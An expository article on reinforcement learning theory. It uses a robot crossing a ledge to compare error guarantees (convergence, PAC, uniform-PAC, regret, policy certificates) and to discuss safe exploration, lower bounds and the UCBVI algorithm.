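# Error guarantees and safe exploration in reinforcement learning: what is proved and what remains open

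## Reinforcement learning in brief, with an example

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, without being shown correct answers. The system takes an action, observes what happens and how much reward follows, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Engineers have used the method for board games such as backgammon and Go, for robots and for energy storage. Anyone who means to rely on such a system has to ask how far its learned behaviour can be from the best possible, and what can go wrong while it is still learning.

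Both questions call for guarantees made before the data are collected. A developer can test a finished system, but a test covers only the situations that came up in it, and someone has to decide beforehand how much data to collect. Harm during learning also has to be limited in advance, because if a robot breaks on its fortieth trial, measuring its failure rate afterward can't prevent the damage. The theory therefore consists of conditional guarantees that, in every environment that meets certain assumptions, a particular algorithm will perform at least this well after a given amount of data, or will cause harm with at most a given probability.

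### A robot on a ledge

A robot stands on cell 1 of a ledge five cells long, and its charger is on cell 5. At each step the robot can walk, which moves it one cell and never fails, or run, which moves it two cells but carries a probability $p$ of slipping into a pit it cannot climb out of. A run from cell 4 moves it only one cell, at the same risk. Reaching the charger earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, and nothing else gives a reward. The robot has a map of the ledge but does not know $p$.

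The standard model for problems of this kind is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states (here the five cells and the pit), actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Its defining property, as Sutton (1999) sets it out in *Open Theoretical Questions in Reinforcement Learning*, is that the present state and action fix the probabilities of the next state and the next reward. How the robot got to cell 3 makes no difference to what happens there. In symbols, the model needs only a table of probabilities

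$$P(s' \mid s, a),$$

the chance of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a matching table of expected rewards $r(s,a)$. On the ledge, $P(3 \mid 1, \text{run}) = 1-p$.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The choice may be random, so the general notation is $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. "Always walk" and "always run" are both policies.

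To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards, and most of the theory gets it by discounting. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes a reward that arrives one step later worth $\gamma$ times as much. The value of a policy from a given state is then the discounted total that it collects on average:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

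The action-value function gives the value of taking action $a$ now, regardless of the policy, and following the policy afterwards.

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s').$$

Walking reaches the charger on the fourth step, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the reward is discounted three times and the value is $0.9^3 = 0.729$. Running reaches it on the second step if both runs succeed, so with $p = 0.05$ the value is $0.9 \times 0.95^2 \approx 0.812$. Running is therefore the better policy, even though it leaves the robot in the pit in almost one crossing out of ten.

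| Slip probability $p$ | Value of always walking | Value of always running | Chance that running ends in the pit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.729 | 0.812 | 9.75% |
| 0.10 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 19% |
| 0.20 | 0.729 | 0.576 | 36% |

Each run replaces two walks, which removes one factor of $\gamma$ from the expected return and adds one factor of $1-p$. Running is therefore better when $1-p$ is larger than $\gamma$, and the break-even point is $p = 0.1$. Falling into the pit lowers the return only because the robot never collects the reward. An owner who also minds losing the robot has to specify that separately, for example as a safety requirement.

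The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, lets us find the best policy without comparing complete policies one by one. It breaks the problem into single steps: the best value of a state is the highest expected sum, over the available actions, of the immediate reward and the discounted best value of the next state.

$$V^{*}(s) = \max_{a}\left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{*}(s') \right].$$

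On the ledge, one can solve it backwards from the charger. With $p = 0.05$, cell 4 is worth 1, because walking once reaches the charger. From cell 3, running is worth 0.95 and walking is worth $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, so the robot should run. Cell 2 is worth 0.855 with either action. From cell 1, running is worth $0.95 \times 0.9 \times 0.95 \approx 0.812$ and walking is worth $0.9 \times 0.855 \approx 0.770$. A robot that knew $p$ could calculate these values directly and would not need to learn.

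Some of the theory uses a fixed number of steps per episode, the horizon $H$, in place of discounting. The value is then a plain sum:

$$V_H^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

This choice can change the best policy. With $H = 4$ and no discounting, walking always arrives in time and is worth 1, so there is never a reason to run. With $H = 3$, walking all the way never arrives in time, and the best policy is to run once and walk twice, for a value of $1-p$. In discounted problems, $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as the horizon because it is the sum of the weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$. This gives 10 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. Error bounds typically grow with $H$ or $1/(1-\gamma)$.

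### What it takes to learn the slip rate

Suppose the true slip rate is 0.05 but the robot starts with an estimate of 0.2. It walks, collects 0.729 per crossing, and never sees anything that would correct the estimate, so it keeps losing about 0.083 on every crossing. Researchers call this the conflict between exploration, trying actions in order to learn about them, and exploitation, using the action that looks best so far. A crude remedy is the ε-greedy rule, which takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. On the ledge, this rule occasionally makes the robot run, which risks a fall into the pit.

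How many runs would be enough? Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, gives an answer that holds whatever $p$ turns out to be. Take $n$ independent observations, each between 0 and 1, with true mean $\mu$ and observed average $\hat\mu$. Then

$$\Pr\left(|\hat{\mu} - \mu| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^{2}}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to $\delta$, the failure probability we are willing to accept, gives $n \ge \ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$. If a slip counts as 1 and a successful run as 0, the robot needs $\ln(40)/0.005$, or 738 runs, to know $p$ to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. That accuracy is enough to pick the better of the two policies whenever the true $p$ lies more than 0.05 from the break-even point. Tightening the accuracy to 0.01 raises the number to 18,445, because the number of runs is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$.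 Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% at the original accuracy only about doubles the number, to 1,521. Many guarantees in reinforcement learning combine an accuracy $\varepsilon$ with a failure probability $\delta$ in this way, which is called the PAC form. Others bound the regret, which is the total reward lost during learning.

What those 738 runs cost depends on how the learner gets its data, and the theory distinguishes three arrangements.

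With a simulator that accepts queries at any state, the learner can sample the outcome of a run from cell 3 any number of times without first reaching cell 3. Each sample takes computing time, but a slip in the simulator does no harm.

In live interaction, the learner has to reach a state before it can try anything there, and it cannot undo the outcome. At a slip rate of 0.05, 738 runs mean about 37 falls. These are a nuisance if a technician lifts the robot out each time, but if nobody does, the experiment cannot in practice be finished. The first fall comes after 20 runs on average, and the chance of 738 runs without one is about 4 in $10^{17}$.

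In the last arrangement, the learner has only a fixed log of what some earlier system did. It cannot fall, but it also cannot choose which actions to try. If the log comes from a robot that always walked, even a million recorded crossings contain no information about $p$, however they are analyzed.

### Convergence in the limit, and what Sutton asked in 1999

The early theory had little to offer on numbers like 738. Its best-known result concerns Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989. The algorithm keeps a table with one estimate for each state and action, and after every step it moves the relevant entry a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a fresh estimate:

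$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\right].$$

In 1992 Watkins and Peter Dayan proved that in a finite MDP the table converges to the optimal action values. The proof requires that the learner try every action in every state infinitely often and that the step sizes shrink neither too fast nor too slowly.

A theorem of this type doesn't bound how long convergence takes. It would still hold for an algorithm that output nonsense for its first trillion steps and then behaved like Q-learning. The condition is also a problem for the robot, because running infinitely often with $p > 0$ means falling infinitely often. The proof relies on the unstated assumption that someone always puts the learner back after a fall.

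Seven years later Richard Sutton, who wrote the field's standard textbook with Andrew Barto, listed open theoretical questions. Gordon reports in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* that the list had four questions, which Sutton considered "particularly important, pressing, or opportune". Two are only about whether a standard algorithm eventually converges.

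One of these concerns SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. SARSA updates towards the value of the next action the learner actually takes, whereas Q-learning uses the value of the best available action. Sutton asked how SARSA behaves when a formula with adjustable weights replaces the table. Gordon proved that the weights end up in a bounded region, at least when the policy stays fixed within each episode, though within it they may keep oscillating between different policies. Gordon acknowledged that the bound is too loose to give much reason to think the resulting values are useful. More than twenty years later, Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022) wrote in *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* that the behaviour of ordinary SARSA, which changes its policy at every step, was still unclear. Earlier proofs of convergence to a single point required the policy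 to respond so weakly to the estimates that its choices were nearly random. Zhang and colleagues dropped that requirement for a version that keeps the weights within a fixed ball, and proved a rate of convergence, but again only to a region. The convergence of Q-learning with such formulas was also uncertain. In 2008 Melo and Meyn called it a long-standing open question in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, and proved it under extra conditions.

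The other convergence question arises even when the learner stores its estimates in a table rather than approximating them with a formula. It concerns Monte Carlo control with exploring starts. Each episode begins with a state and action, chosen so that every pair has a chance of being picked. The learner then follows whichever policy currently looks best and averages the complete returns it observes. Sutton found it "hard to imagine any RL method simpler or more likely to converge", but had no proof. Convergence is hard to prove because a tiny change in the estimates can switch the policy, which abruptly changes the returns being averaged. Tsitsiklis (2002), in *On the Convergence of Optimistic Policy Iteration*, proved convergence for discounted problems in which every state-action pair starts an episode equally often, and warned that the result was fragile.

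*Exploring Starts Are Not Enough* (Oliviers and Vinnicombe, 2026) has since shown that learning can settle on the wrong values. Its first example is a loop of three states where moving on gives a reward of 1 and staying put gives 0. Oliviers and Vinnicombe chose the starting state-action pairs by a rule that depends on the current estimates, and updated only the pair that began each episode. From one set of initial estimates, 99.6% of their simulated runs settled at a point where both actions appeared to be worth about 1.615 in every state, although always moving is worth about 5.3. Because each estimate is an average, corrections to an action's estimates shrink as the learner updates them more often. When the learner finds the best policy, the estimates for the neglected action therefore rise faster and catch up, and the learner switches away from that policy again. Dividing each step size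 by the probability of starting with that action in that state removes the effect, and they prove that this version converges to the optimum.

Sutton's remark was about a different variant, which updates every pair at its first appearance in an episode. For that variant, they built a loop of 13 states and simulated 40,000 runs of a billion steps each. Runs that began later in the averaging process escaped from the wrong answer less often, and eight that began very late were all still stuck after $10^{12}$ steps. This is strong evidence but not yet a proof, since every run might still escape eventually.

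The third question is the one most closely related to how much data learning takes. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines bootstrapping as updating an estimate from other learned estimates without waiting for the complete return. After one step from cell 1 to cell 2, a robot that bootstraps can update its value for cell 1 using the reward from that step plus $\gamma$ times its current estimate for cell 2. A Monte Carlo learner waits until the episode ends. Intermediate methods use the rewards from $n$ steps and an estimate of the remaining return.

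Bootstrapping had worked well in practice, and Sutton asked for a theory of its efficiency, though he conceded that it was unclear exactly what one should prove. The classical theory helps little. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (2023) points out that its main guarantee for approximate value functions is convergence to an answer with a larger mean-squared error than the Monte Carlo answer. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) derives finite-time error bounds as explicit functions of $n$, which sets the amount of bootstrapping, so the guarantees for different settings can be compared. But these are upper bounds, and without matching lower bounds, a setting of $n$ may have a worse guarantee only because nobody has analysed it well enough. Sutton's question therefore remains open.

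## What an error guarantee can promise

Sutton's questions were mostly about whether learning eventually reaches the right answer. Anyone with a limited number of trials needs a quantitative guarantee. Theorists have defined several that measure different things, so a learner can meet one while doing very badly on another.

To compare them on the ledge, suppose for now that a technician puts the robot back on cell 1 before every crossing, even after a fall. Each crossing is then an episode. In episode $k$ the learner follows a policy $\pi_k$, and its optimality gap is

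$$\Delta_k = V^{*}(s_1) - V^{\pi_k}(s_1),$$

the average reward it gives up by not following the best policy. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, treat the common guarantees as different summaries of this one sequence of gaps. At a slip rate of 0.2, for example, walking is best. Always running has a gap of 0.153, and running once and then walking has a gap of 0.081.

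Convergence in the limit means that $\Pr(\lim_{k\to\infty}\Delta_k = 0) = 1$. The Q-learning theorem doesn't guarantee even this, because it concerns the learner's table and not its behaviour. If a robot takes a random action 5% of the time, its table will converge to the correct values, but the random actions will still sometimes take it into the pit. For the behaviour to converge too, random actions must become ever rarer without stopping altogether. Lecture notes from the Technion take this condition from work by Singh and colleagues in 2000.

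### A good policy at the end

A PAC guarantee on the final policy gives a number of episodes $N(\varepsilon,\delta)$ after which the learner, in every environment that the theorem covers, stops and outputs a policy $\hat\pi$ with

$$\Pr\left(V^{*}(s_1) - V^{\hat\pi}(s_1) > \varepsilon\right) \le \delta.$$

The 738 runs from the ledge calculation yield such a guarantee. Suppose a learner starts 738 crossings with a run, walks the rest of the way each time, and estimates $p$ from the slips. It outputs "always run" if the estimate is below 0.1 and "always walk" otherwise. With 95% confidence, it chooses wrongly only if $p$ is within 0.05 of the break-even point, where the wrong choice lowers the expected return by less than 0.084 per crossing. The learner is therefore PAC with $\varepsilon = 0.084$ and $\delta = 0.05$ on every ledge of this kind. This holds even when $p = 1$ and the robot falls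 in all 738 training episodes before outputting the best policy.

Guarantees of this form place no condition on the episodes that run while the algorithm converges, so in a clinical trial they would protect only the patients who come after it. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless argues for them on the grounds that a trial cannot give patients a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while the algorithm learns.

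### Mistakes and losses along the way

An older criterion does cover the learning period. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, considered a learner that nobody ever resets and that has no separate training phase. He counted the time steps at which it falls short:

$$\#\left\{t : V^{\mathcal{A}_t}(s_t) < V^{*}(s_t) - \varepsilon\right\}.$$

Here $V^{\mathcal{A}_t}(s_t)$ is the discounted reward the algorithm can expect from its current state onwards, including the effect of anything it learns later. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, call an algorithm PAC-MDP if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, this count stays below some polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$. The limit doesn't grow with the length of the run. However, as Strehl and colleagues point out,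 the definition doesn't restrict when the mistakes happen or how bad they are, so a robot could behave perfectly for ten years and still make its remaining mistakes in the eleventh.

With resets, the matching quantity is $N_\varepsilon$, the number of episodes whose gap exceeds $\varepsilon$. Many papers call a bound on $N_\varepsilon$ simply "PAC", so readers have to check whether a PAC theorem is about the final policy or the number of mistakes.

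Regret adds up the gaps instead of counting them:

$$\text{Reg}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Delta_k.$$

If regret grows like $\sqrt{K}$, the average loss per episode shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$, so theorists regard such a bound as a success. But a robot that meets the bound can still fall many times. At $p = 0.2$, a robot that runs in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on (the perfect squares) and walks in all the others has regret of at most $0.153\sqrt{K}$.

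| Episodes | Crossings by running | Regret | Expected falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 15.3 | 36 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 153 | 360 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,530 | 3,600 |

This robot falls less and less often per crossing, but its total number of falls grows without limit. For any $\varepsilon$ below 0.153 it also makes infinitely many mistakes, so a regret bound doesn't imply a bound on $N_\varepsilon$. Dann and colleagues prove this in general with a very similar construction, and they conclude that in medicine an algorithm with optimal regret could give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment.

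Steier's claim that sufficiently tight regret analyses convert back to PAC guarantees is right for the final policy but wrong for the count of mistakes. If expected regret is at most $C\sqrt{K}$, then a policy drawn at random from the learner's $K$ policies has an expected gap of at most $C/\sqrt{K}$. By Markov's inequality, the gap exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $C/(\varepsilon\sqrt{K})$, which equals $\delta$ after $K = C^2/(\varepsilon\delta)^2$ episodes. The robot that runs on perfect squares is a counterexample for the count of mistakes.

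### Uniform-PAC

The opposite conversion, from a mistake bound to a regret bound, also works badly. A learner that is PAC for one chosen $\varepsilon$ may settle on a policy with a gap of $\varepsilon/2$ and keep it forever, and many algorithms in effect stop learning once they are within $\varepsilon$. Their regret then grows in proportion to $K$. If $K$ is known in advance and the mistake bound is $C/\varepsilon^2$, the regret is at most about $HC/\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon K$. The best choice of $\varepsilon$ then gives a rate of $K^{2/3}$, worse than $\sqrt{K}$.

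Dann and colleagues fixed this by requiring the mistake bound to hold at all accuracies at once. An algorithm is uniform-PAC if

$$\Pr\left(\text{there is an } \varepsilon > 0 \text{ with } N_\varepsilon > F(1/\varepsilon, \log(1/\delta))\right) \le \delta,$$

where $F$ is a polynomial that may also depend on the numbers of states and actions and the horizon. Their theorem says that if $F$ is of order $C_1/\varepsilon + C_2/\varepsilon^2$ up to logarithmic factors, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the gaps converge to zero and, for every $K$,

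$$\text{Reg}(K) = \tilde{O}\left(\sqrt{C_2 K} + \max\{C_1, C_2\}\right).$$

The tilde means that the expression leaves out logarithmic factors.

The proof is short in the simplest case, $N_\varepsilon \le C/\varepsilon^2$ with rewards that add up to at most $H$. Regret is the area under the curve of $N_\varepsilon$ against $\varepsilon$, because an episode with gap $\Delta_k$ contributes 1 to the count at every level below $\Delta_k$. In $K$ episodes the count can't exceed $K$ either, so

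$$\text{Reg}(K) \le \int_0^{H} \min\left\{K, \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\right\} d\varepsilon \le 2\sqrt{CK}.$$

The two limits cross at $\varepsilon = \sqrt{C/K}$, and the areas on either side of that point are each at most $\sqrt{CK}$.

Existing algorithms did not meet the new definition because of how they explore. They add a bonus to the estimated value of each action to allow for uncertainty. In algorithms with regret bounds, this bonus typically has size $\sqrt{\log K/n}$ after $n$ trials of the action. Because $\log K$ keeps growing, such an algorithm returns to every action infinitely often. Dann and colleagues' algorithm, UBEV, uses a bonus of order $\sqrt{\log\log n/n}$, which shrinks as the action is tried more often and does not grow again, because it depends only on the number of trials.

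On the ledge with $p = 0.2$, uniform-PAC comes closer than the other criteria to limiting harm. Any fixed choice of actions that includes a run has a gap of at least 0.081. So with probability $1-\delta$, a uniform-PAC learner that doesn't randomize will run in only finitely many episodes, and it can fall at most once in each. But the limit on falls depends on the gap, which depends on the slip rate the robot is trying to learn.

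### A bound for the next episode

None of these criteria tells an operator anything about tomorrow's episode in particular. Dann, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Certificates*, note that performance can drop sharply during training, for instance when the learner enters a new part of the state space. They require the algorithm to output an interval $I_k$ and a number $\varepsilon_k$ before each episode, such that

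$$\Pr\left(\text{for all } k:\; V^{\pi_k}(s_1) \in I_k \text{ and } \Delta_k \le \varepsilon_k\right) \ge 1-\delta.$$

An algorithm could satisfy this trivially by always outputting the largest possible gap, so the definition also limits either the sum of the $\varepsilon_k$ or the number of episodes in which $\varepsilon_k$ exceeds any given threshold. The threshold version implies uniform-PAC.

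Algorithms that explore by optimism can produce certificates with little extra computation. They already compute an upper bound on the best achievable value, and the same data give a lower bound on the value of the current policy. The certificate is the difference between these bounds. Suppose the robot's data show that $p$ is between 0 and 0.1. Always running then has a value between 0.729 and 0.9, the best policy has a value of at most 0.9, and the certified gap is 0.171. (A real certificate would need somewhat wider margins because it has to hold in all episodes together.) If that gap is too large, the operator can step in before the crossing starts.

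The certificate bounds the policy's average return, not the result of the next crossing, as Dann, Li and colleagues note. A crossing by running earns 0.9 if it succeeds and 0 if the agent falls. The interval from 0.729 to 0.9 excludes the return from a fall, yet the policy's average return would still lie within it if the agent fell in as many as 19% of crossings.

### What the bound averages over

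Two theorems that both bound "the regret" can offer quite different protection. An expected bound limits $\mathbb{E}[\text{Reg}(K)]$, the average over all possible training runs. A high-probability bound guarantees that $\Pr(\text{Reg}(K) > F(K,\delta)) \le \delta$ but doesn't limit the regret in the remaining training runs. Suppose a robot at $p = 0.2$ tosses a biased coin before training to choose how it will always cross, running with probability 0.05 and walking otherwise. Its regret is zero with 95% probability, but its expected regret is about $0.0077K$, and one such robot in twenty falls in 36% of its crossings for as long as it operates.

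To turn a high-probability bound into an expected one, theorists assume the maximum regret, $HK$, in the runs where the bound fails. This adds $\delta H K$ to the bound, and they then choose $\delta$ near $1/K$. *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) shows how this step adds extra factors of $\log K$ to the standard algorithms' bounds. Conversely, a bound on expected regret allows rare large losses, since an expected regret of 100 is compatible with a 1% chance of losing 10,000.

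Dann and colleagues proved that no algorithm can have both a finite bound on its mistakes at small $\varepsilon$ and an expected regret that grows more slowly than $K$, even when the problem has a single state and two actions. Suppose action 1 gives a reward with probability $1/2 + \alpha/2$ and action 2 with probability $1/2$. If the mistake bound is finite, there is some chance that the learner tries action 2 at most $N$ times, for some finite $N$. Now raise action 2's reward probability to $1/2 + \alpha$, which makes it the better action. The same observations are still possible, so with some positive probability the learner again abandons action 2. It then loses $\alpha/2$ in expected reward in every later episode, so its expected regret grows in proportion to $K$. A Uniform-PAC guarantee avoids this contradiction because its regret bound may fail with probability $\delta$.

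The same argument applies to the ledge, where a learner can get information about $p$ only by running. If its expected regret grows more slowly than $K$ on every ledge, it can never permanently stop running when $p = 0.2$, so it will fall infinitely often.

### Worst case or this case

A minimax bound holds for the hardest environment with a given number of states, actions and steps, and in regret it typically grows like $\sqrt{K}$. An instance-dependent bound uses properties of the environment at hand. The usual one is the gap between the best action in a state and some other action, which *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (2025) defines for each step $h$ of an episode as

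$$\Delta_h(s,a) = V_h^{*}(s) - Q_h^{*}(s,a).$$

Bounds of this kind usually grow like $\log K$ divided by the smallest positive gap. For large $K$, this is far less than $\sqrt{K}$. On the ledge, the smallest positive gap is about 0.04 at $p = 0.05$ but below 0.001 at $p = 0.099$, which makes the bound about fifty times larger. The owner can't compute this bound beforehand without knowing $p$, so the minimax bound is usually the only one available for deciding how much data to collect.

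The dependence on $K$ can also differ between expected and high-probability bounds. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) proves that the $\log K$ is unavoidable in expected regret, and notes that some earlier high-probability bounds have no explicit dependence on $K$.

Judged by its worst case over all environments, a low-regret algorithm is about as good as any at finding a near-optimal final policy, but in particular environments it can do far worse than the alternatives. *Beyond No Regret* (2021) constructs environments with $S$ states where a low-regret algorithm needs a number of samples exponential in $S$ to learn the best policy, while an algorithm designed for that task needs only a polynomial number. Roughly, this happens because keeping regret low means avoiding low-reward actions, which are sometimes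 the informative ones. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a case with the opposite error, where converting a regret bound into a sample size yields a number too small for any correct PAC algorithm. Regret is therefore a poor basis for choosing an algorithm when a developer needs only a good final policy and can tolerate bad episodes in a simulator.

### The algorithm or the policy in hand

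The $\delta$ in a PAC theorem is a failure rate over training runs. If twenty teams each run a learner with $\delta = 0.05$, on average one of them might get a policy that misses the target, and that team couldn't tell from the theorem. To evaluate its own policy, a team has to test it on fresh crossings. As with the slip rate, 738 crossings are enough to estimate the policy's value to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Bounding how far the policy falls short of the best one also requires an upper bound on $V^{*}$. Reusing the training data for the test is risky because, as Dann, Li and colleagues point out, standard evaluation methods give little or no guarantee for a policy computed from the same data.

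A theorem about an algorithm also applies only to the version that was analysed. Dann and colleagues compared several methods on small random problems, the smallest with 5 states, 3 actions and 10 steps. Three of the methods wait for a prescribed amount of data before they update. With the waiting times that their proofs require, none would have changed its policy in ten million episodes. Dann and colleagues shortened the waits by a factor of a thousand for two methods and a million for the third, and acknowledged that the guarantees no longer applied.

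### The robot that is already in the pit

So far the technician has rescued the robot after each fall. Now suppose that nobody rescues it, and that reaching the charger sends it back to cell 1. This is the setting of Kakade's count, in which the robot has a single uninterrupted run. The break-even slip rate is still 0.1.

A robot that always runs meets the PAC-MDP standard here without learning anything. If $p$ is 0.1 or less, running is optimal and the robot makes no mistakes. If $p$ is larger, each run may count as a mistake, but only until the robot falls. In the pit, the robot's value and the best achievable value are both zero, so it makes no more mistakes. The chance of surviving 29 runs is below $0.9^{29}$, which is less than 5%. So with 95% confidence the robot makes at most 29 mistakes in total, on every ledge of this kind and at every $\varepsilon$. A robot that always walks fails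 the same standard at $p = 0.05$, because it makes a mistake at every step forever (for $\varepsilon = 0.5$, say).

This happens because the count compares the learner with the best possible performance from its current state. Kakade said explicitly that his guarantee covers only the states the learner happens to visit. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) raises the same objection to convergence in the limit, because an agent that jumps into a trap is asymptotically optimal, given that it is in the trap.

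Regret can have the same blind spot, depending on how it compares the learner with the reference policy. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, criticise definitions that evaluate both on the learner's own sequence of states. They let the reference policy follow its own path from the same starting state. Under that definition, the fallen robot forever earns a quarter of a reward less per step than one that walks.

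This counts the fall as part of the regret, but most regret theorems assume that no such fall can happen. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, list the usual assumptions: rewards are bounded, and either the environment resets after each episode or every state is reachable from every other. But most physical systems would break before they had explored much, according to *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012). A later section explains why no learner can guarantee low regret without such an assumption, prior knowledge or outside help.

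### Matching the guarantee to the question

| What the owner wants to know | Guarantee to ask for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Will learning get there at all? | Convergence in the limit | How long it takes |
| How much data do I need before I can use the result? | PAC on the final policy | Everything that happens during training |
| How many poor episodes will there be if learning never stops? | Uniform-PAC | When they occur and, at any one level, how bad they are |
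| How much reward will learning cost over $K$ episodes? | Regret | Whether the cost is a few disasters or many small losses |
| Is the next policy good enough to run? | A policy certificate | The outcome of any single run |

None of these guarantees, as stated, limits falls, because they all measure reward against the best policy for collecting reward, which at $p = 0.05$ is to run. With the technician back at work, a robot that always ran from its first episode would have no regret and make no mistakes at any $\varepsilon$, but it would fall about 97,500 times in a million crossings.

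## Finite problems, where the bounds are nearly settled

The robot on the ledge had to learn only one number, the slip rate. A general problem with $S$ states and $A$ actions has an unknown distribution over next states for each of its $SA$ state-action pairs. A problem is tabular when these pairs are few enough for the learner to keep a separate entry for each. For tabular problems, theorists have found algorithms whose losses grow at the same rate as the proven lower bounds, which no algorithm can beat. The constants in front of those rates are far from settled, and for a problem of modest size they can matter more than the rates.

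### Hiding one good action

A lower bound needs a family of environments so similar that no learner can tell them apart in time. Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020) built such a family in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*. Each episode starts in a waiting state, which the learner may leave at any step up to a deadline. The learner then moves down a tree to a leaf and picks an action there. With probability 1/2 this action leads to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step from the deadline until the episode ends. Otherwise it leads to a bad state, which gives no reward. In one environment all choices are equally good, while in each of the others one combination of leaving time, leaf and action raises the probability of reaching the good state to $1/2+\varepsilon$.

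There are about $H$ leaving times, $S$ leaves and $A$ actions, so the learner faces about $HSA$ combinations and can test only one per episode. If all choices are equally good, some combination gets no more than about $K/(HSA)$ tries in $K$ episodes. Telling a coin with bias $\varepsilon$ from a fair one takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ tosses. With $\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{HSA/K}$, the learner therefore can't tell whether the neglected combination is the good one. If it is, the learner gives up about $\varepsilon H$ in most episodes, which adds up to

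$$K \cdot H \cdot \sqrt{\frac{HSA}{K}} = \sqrt{H^3SAK}.$$

Domingues and colleagues proved that for every algorithm there is an environment in which its expected regret is at least $\sqrt{H^3SAK}/(48\sqrt{6})$, provided $K \ge HSA$. In shorter runs, a learner can lose a fixed fraction of all the available reward. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore gives the benchmark for all run lengths as $\min\{HK, \sqrt{H^3SAK}\}$, up to logarithmic factors.

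Two of the three powers of $H$ arise because one wrong choice can lose a reward at every remaining step. The third arises because an action may be good at step 7 and useless at step 8, so the learner has $HSA$ things to find out instead of $SA$. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, as on the ledge, the bound drops to $\sqrt{H^2SAK}$. The same construction shows that a PAC learning algorithm, which must output an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy, needs at least $H^3SA\ln(1/\delta)/(3456\,\varepsilon^2)$ episodes on average in some environment.

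### Planning with a bonus for uncertainty

The best-known algorithm that reaches this rate is UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), from *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017). It assumes that the learner knows the rewards and has to learn only the transitions. It repeats the same steps in each episode.

1. Estimate the transitions. If action $a$ in state $s$ has led to $s'$ in 3 of 10 tries, set $\hat P(s' \mid s,a) = 0.3$.
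2. Compute a bonus $b(s,a)$ for each pair, which is larger the fewer times the learner has tried it.
3. Plan backwards from the last step, as on the ledge, but with the estimated transitions and the bonus added to the reward:

$$Q_h(s,a) = \min\left\{ r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P_h(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h+1}(s') + b_h(s,a),\; H-h+1 \right\}.$$

4. Act for one episode, always taking the action with the highest $Q_h$.
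5. Add the observed transitions to the counts and start again.

The cap $H-h+1$ is the most reward the learner could still collect from step $h$, and state-action pairs without data get this value. Azar and colleagues chose the bonus so that, with high probability, every $Q_h$ is at least as high as the true optimal value. The regret of an episode is then at most the amount by which $Q_h$ overestimates the value of the learner's policy, which is roughly the sum of the bonuses along the way. So if the policy is not nearly optimal, the learner is visiting pairs with large bonuses, and those visits shrink the bonuses.

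On the ledge, this principle makes the robot run. Suppose $p = 0.2$, so walking is best, and the bonus after $n$ runs is $\sqrt{\ln 20/(2n)}$, the smallest that Hoeffding's inequality allows at 95% confidence. The robot keeps running until its estimated success rate plus the bonus falls below the break-even value of 0.9, which happens after about 150 runs and 30 falls. UCBVI's own bonus is several times larger, so the robot would keep running for much longer.

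Adding up the bonuses gives the regret bound. If the bonus is $H/\sqrt{n}$, then $n$ visits to one entry contribute at most $2H\sqrt{n}$. Spreading $HK$ steps evenly over $HSA$ entries gives the largest total, about $H\sqrt{HSA \cdot HK} = \sqrt{H^4SAK}$. This is too large by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$.

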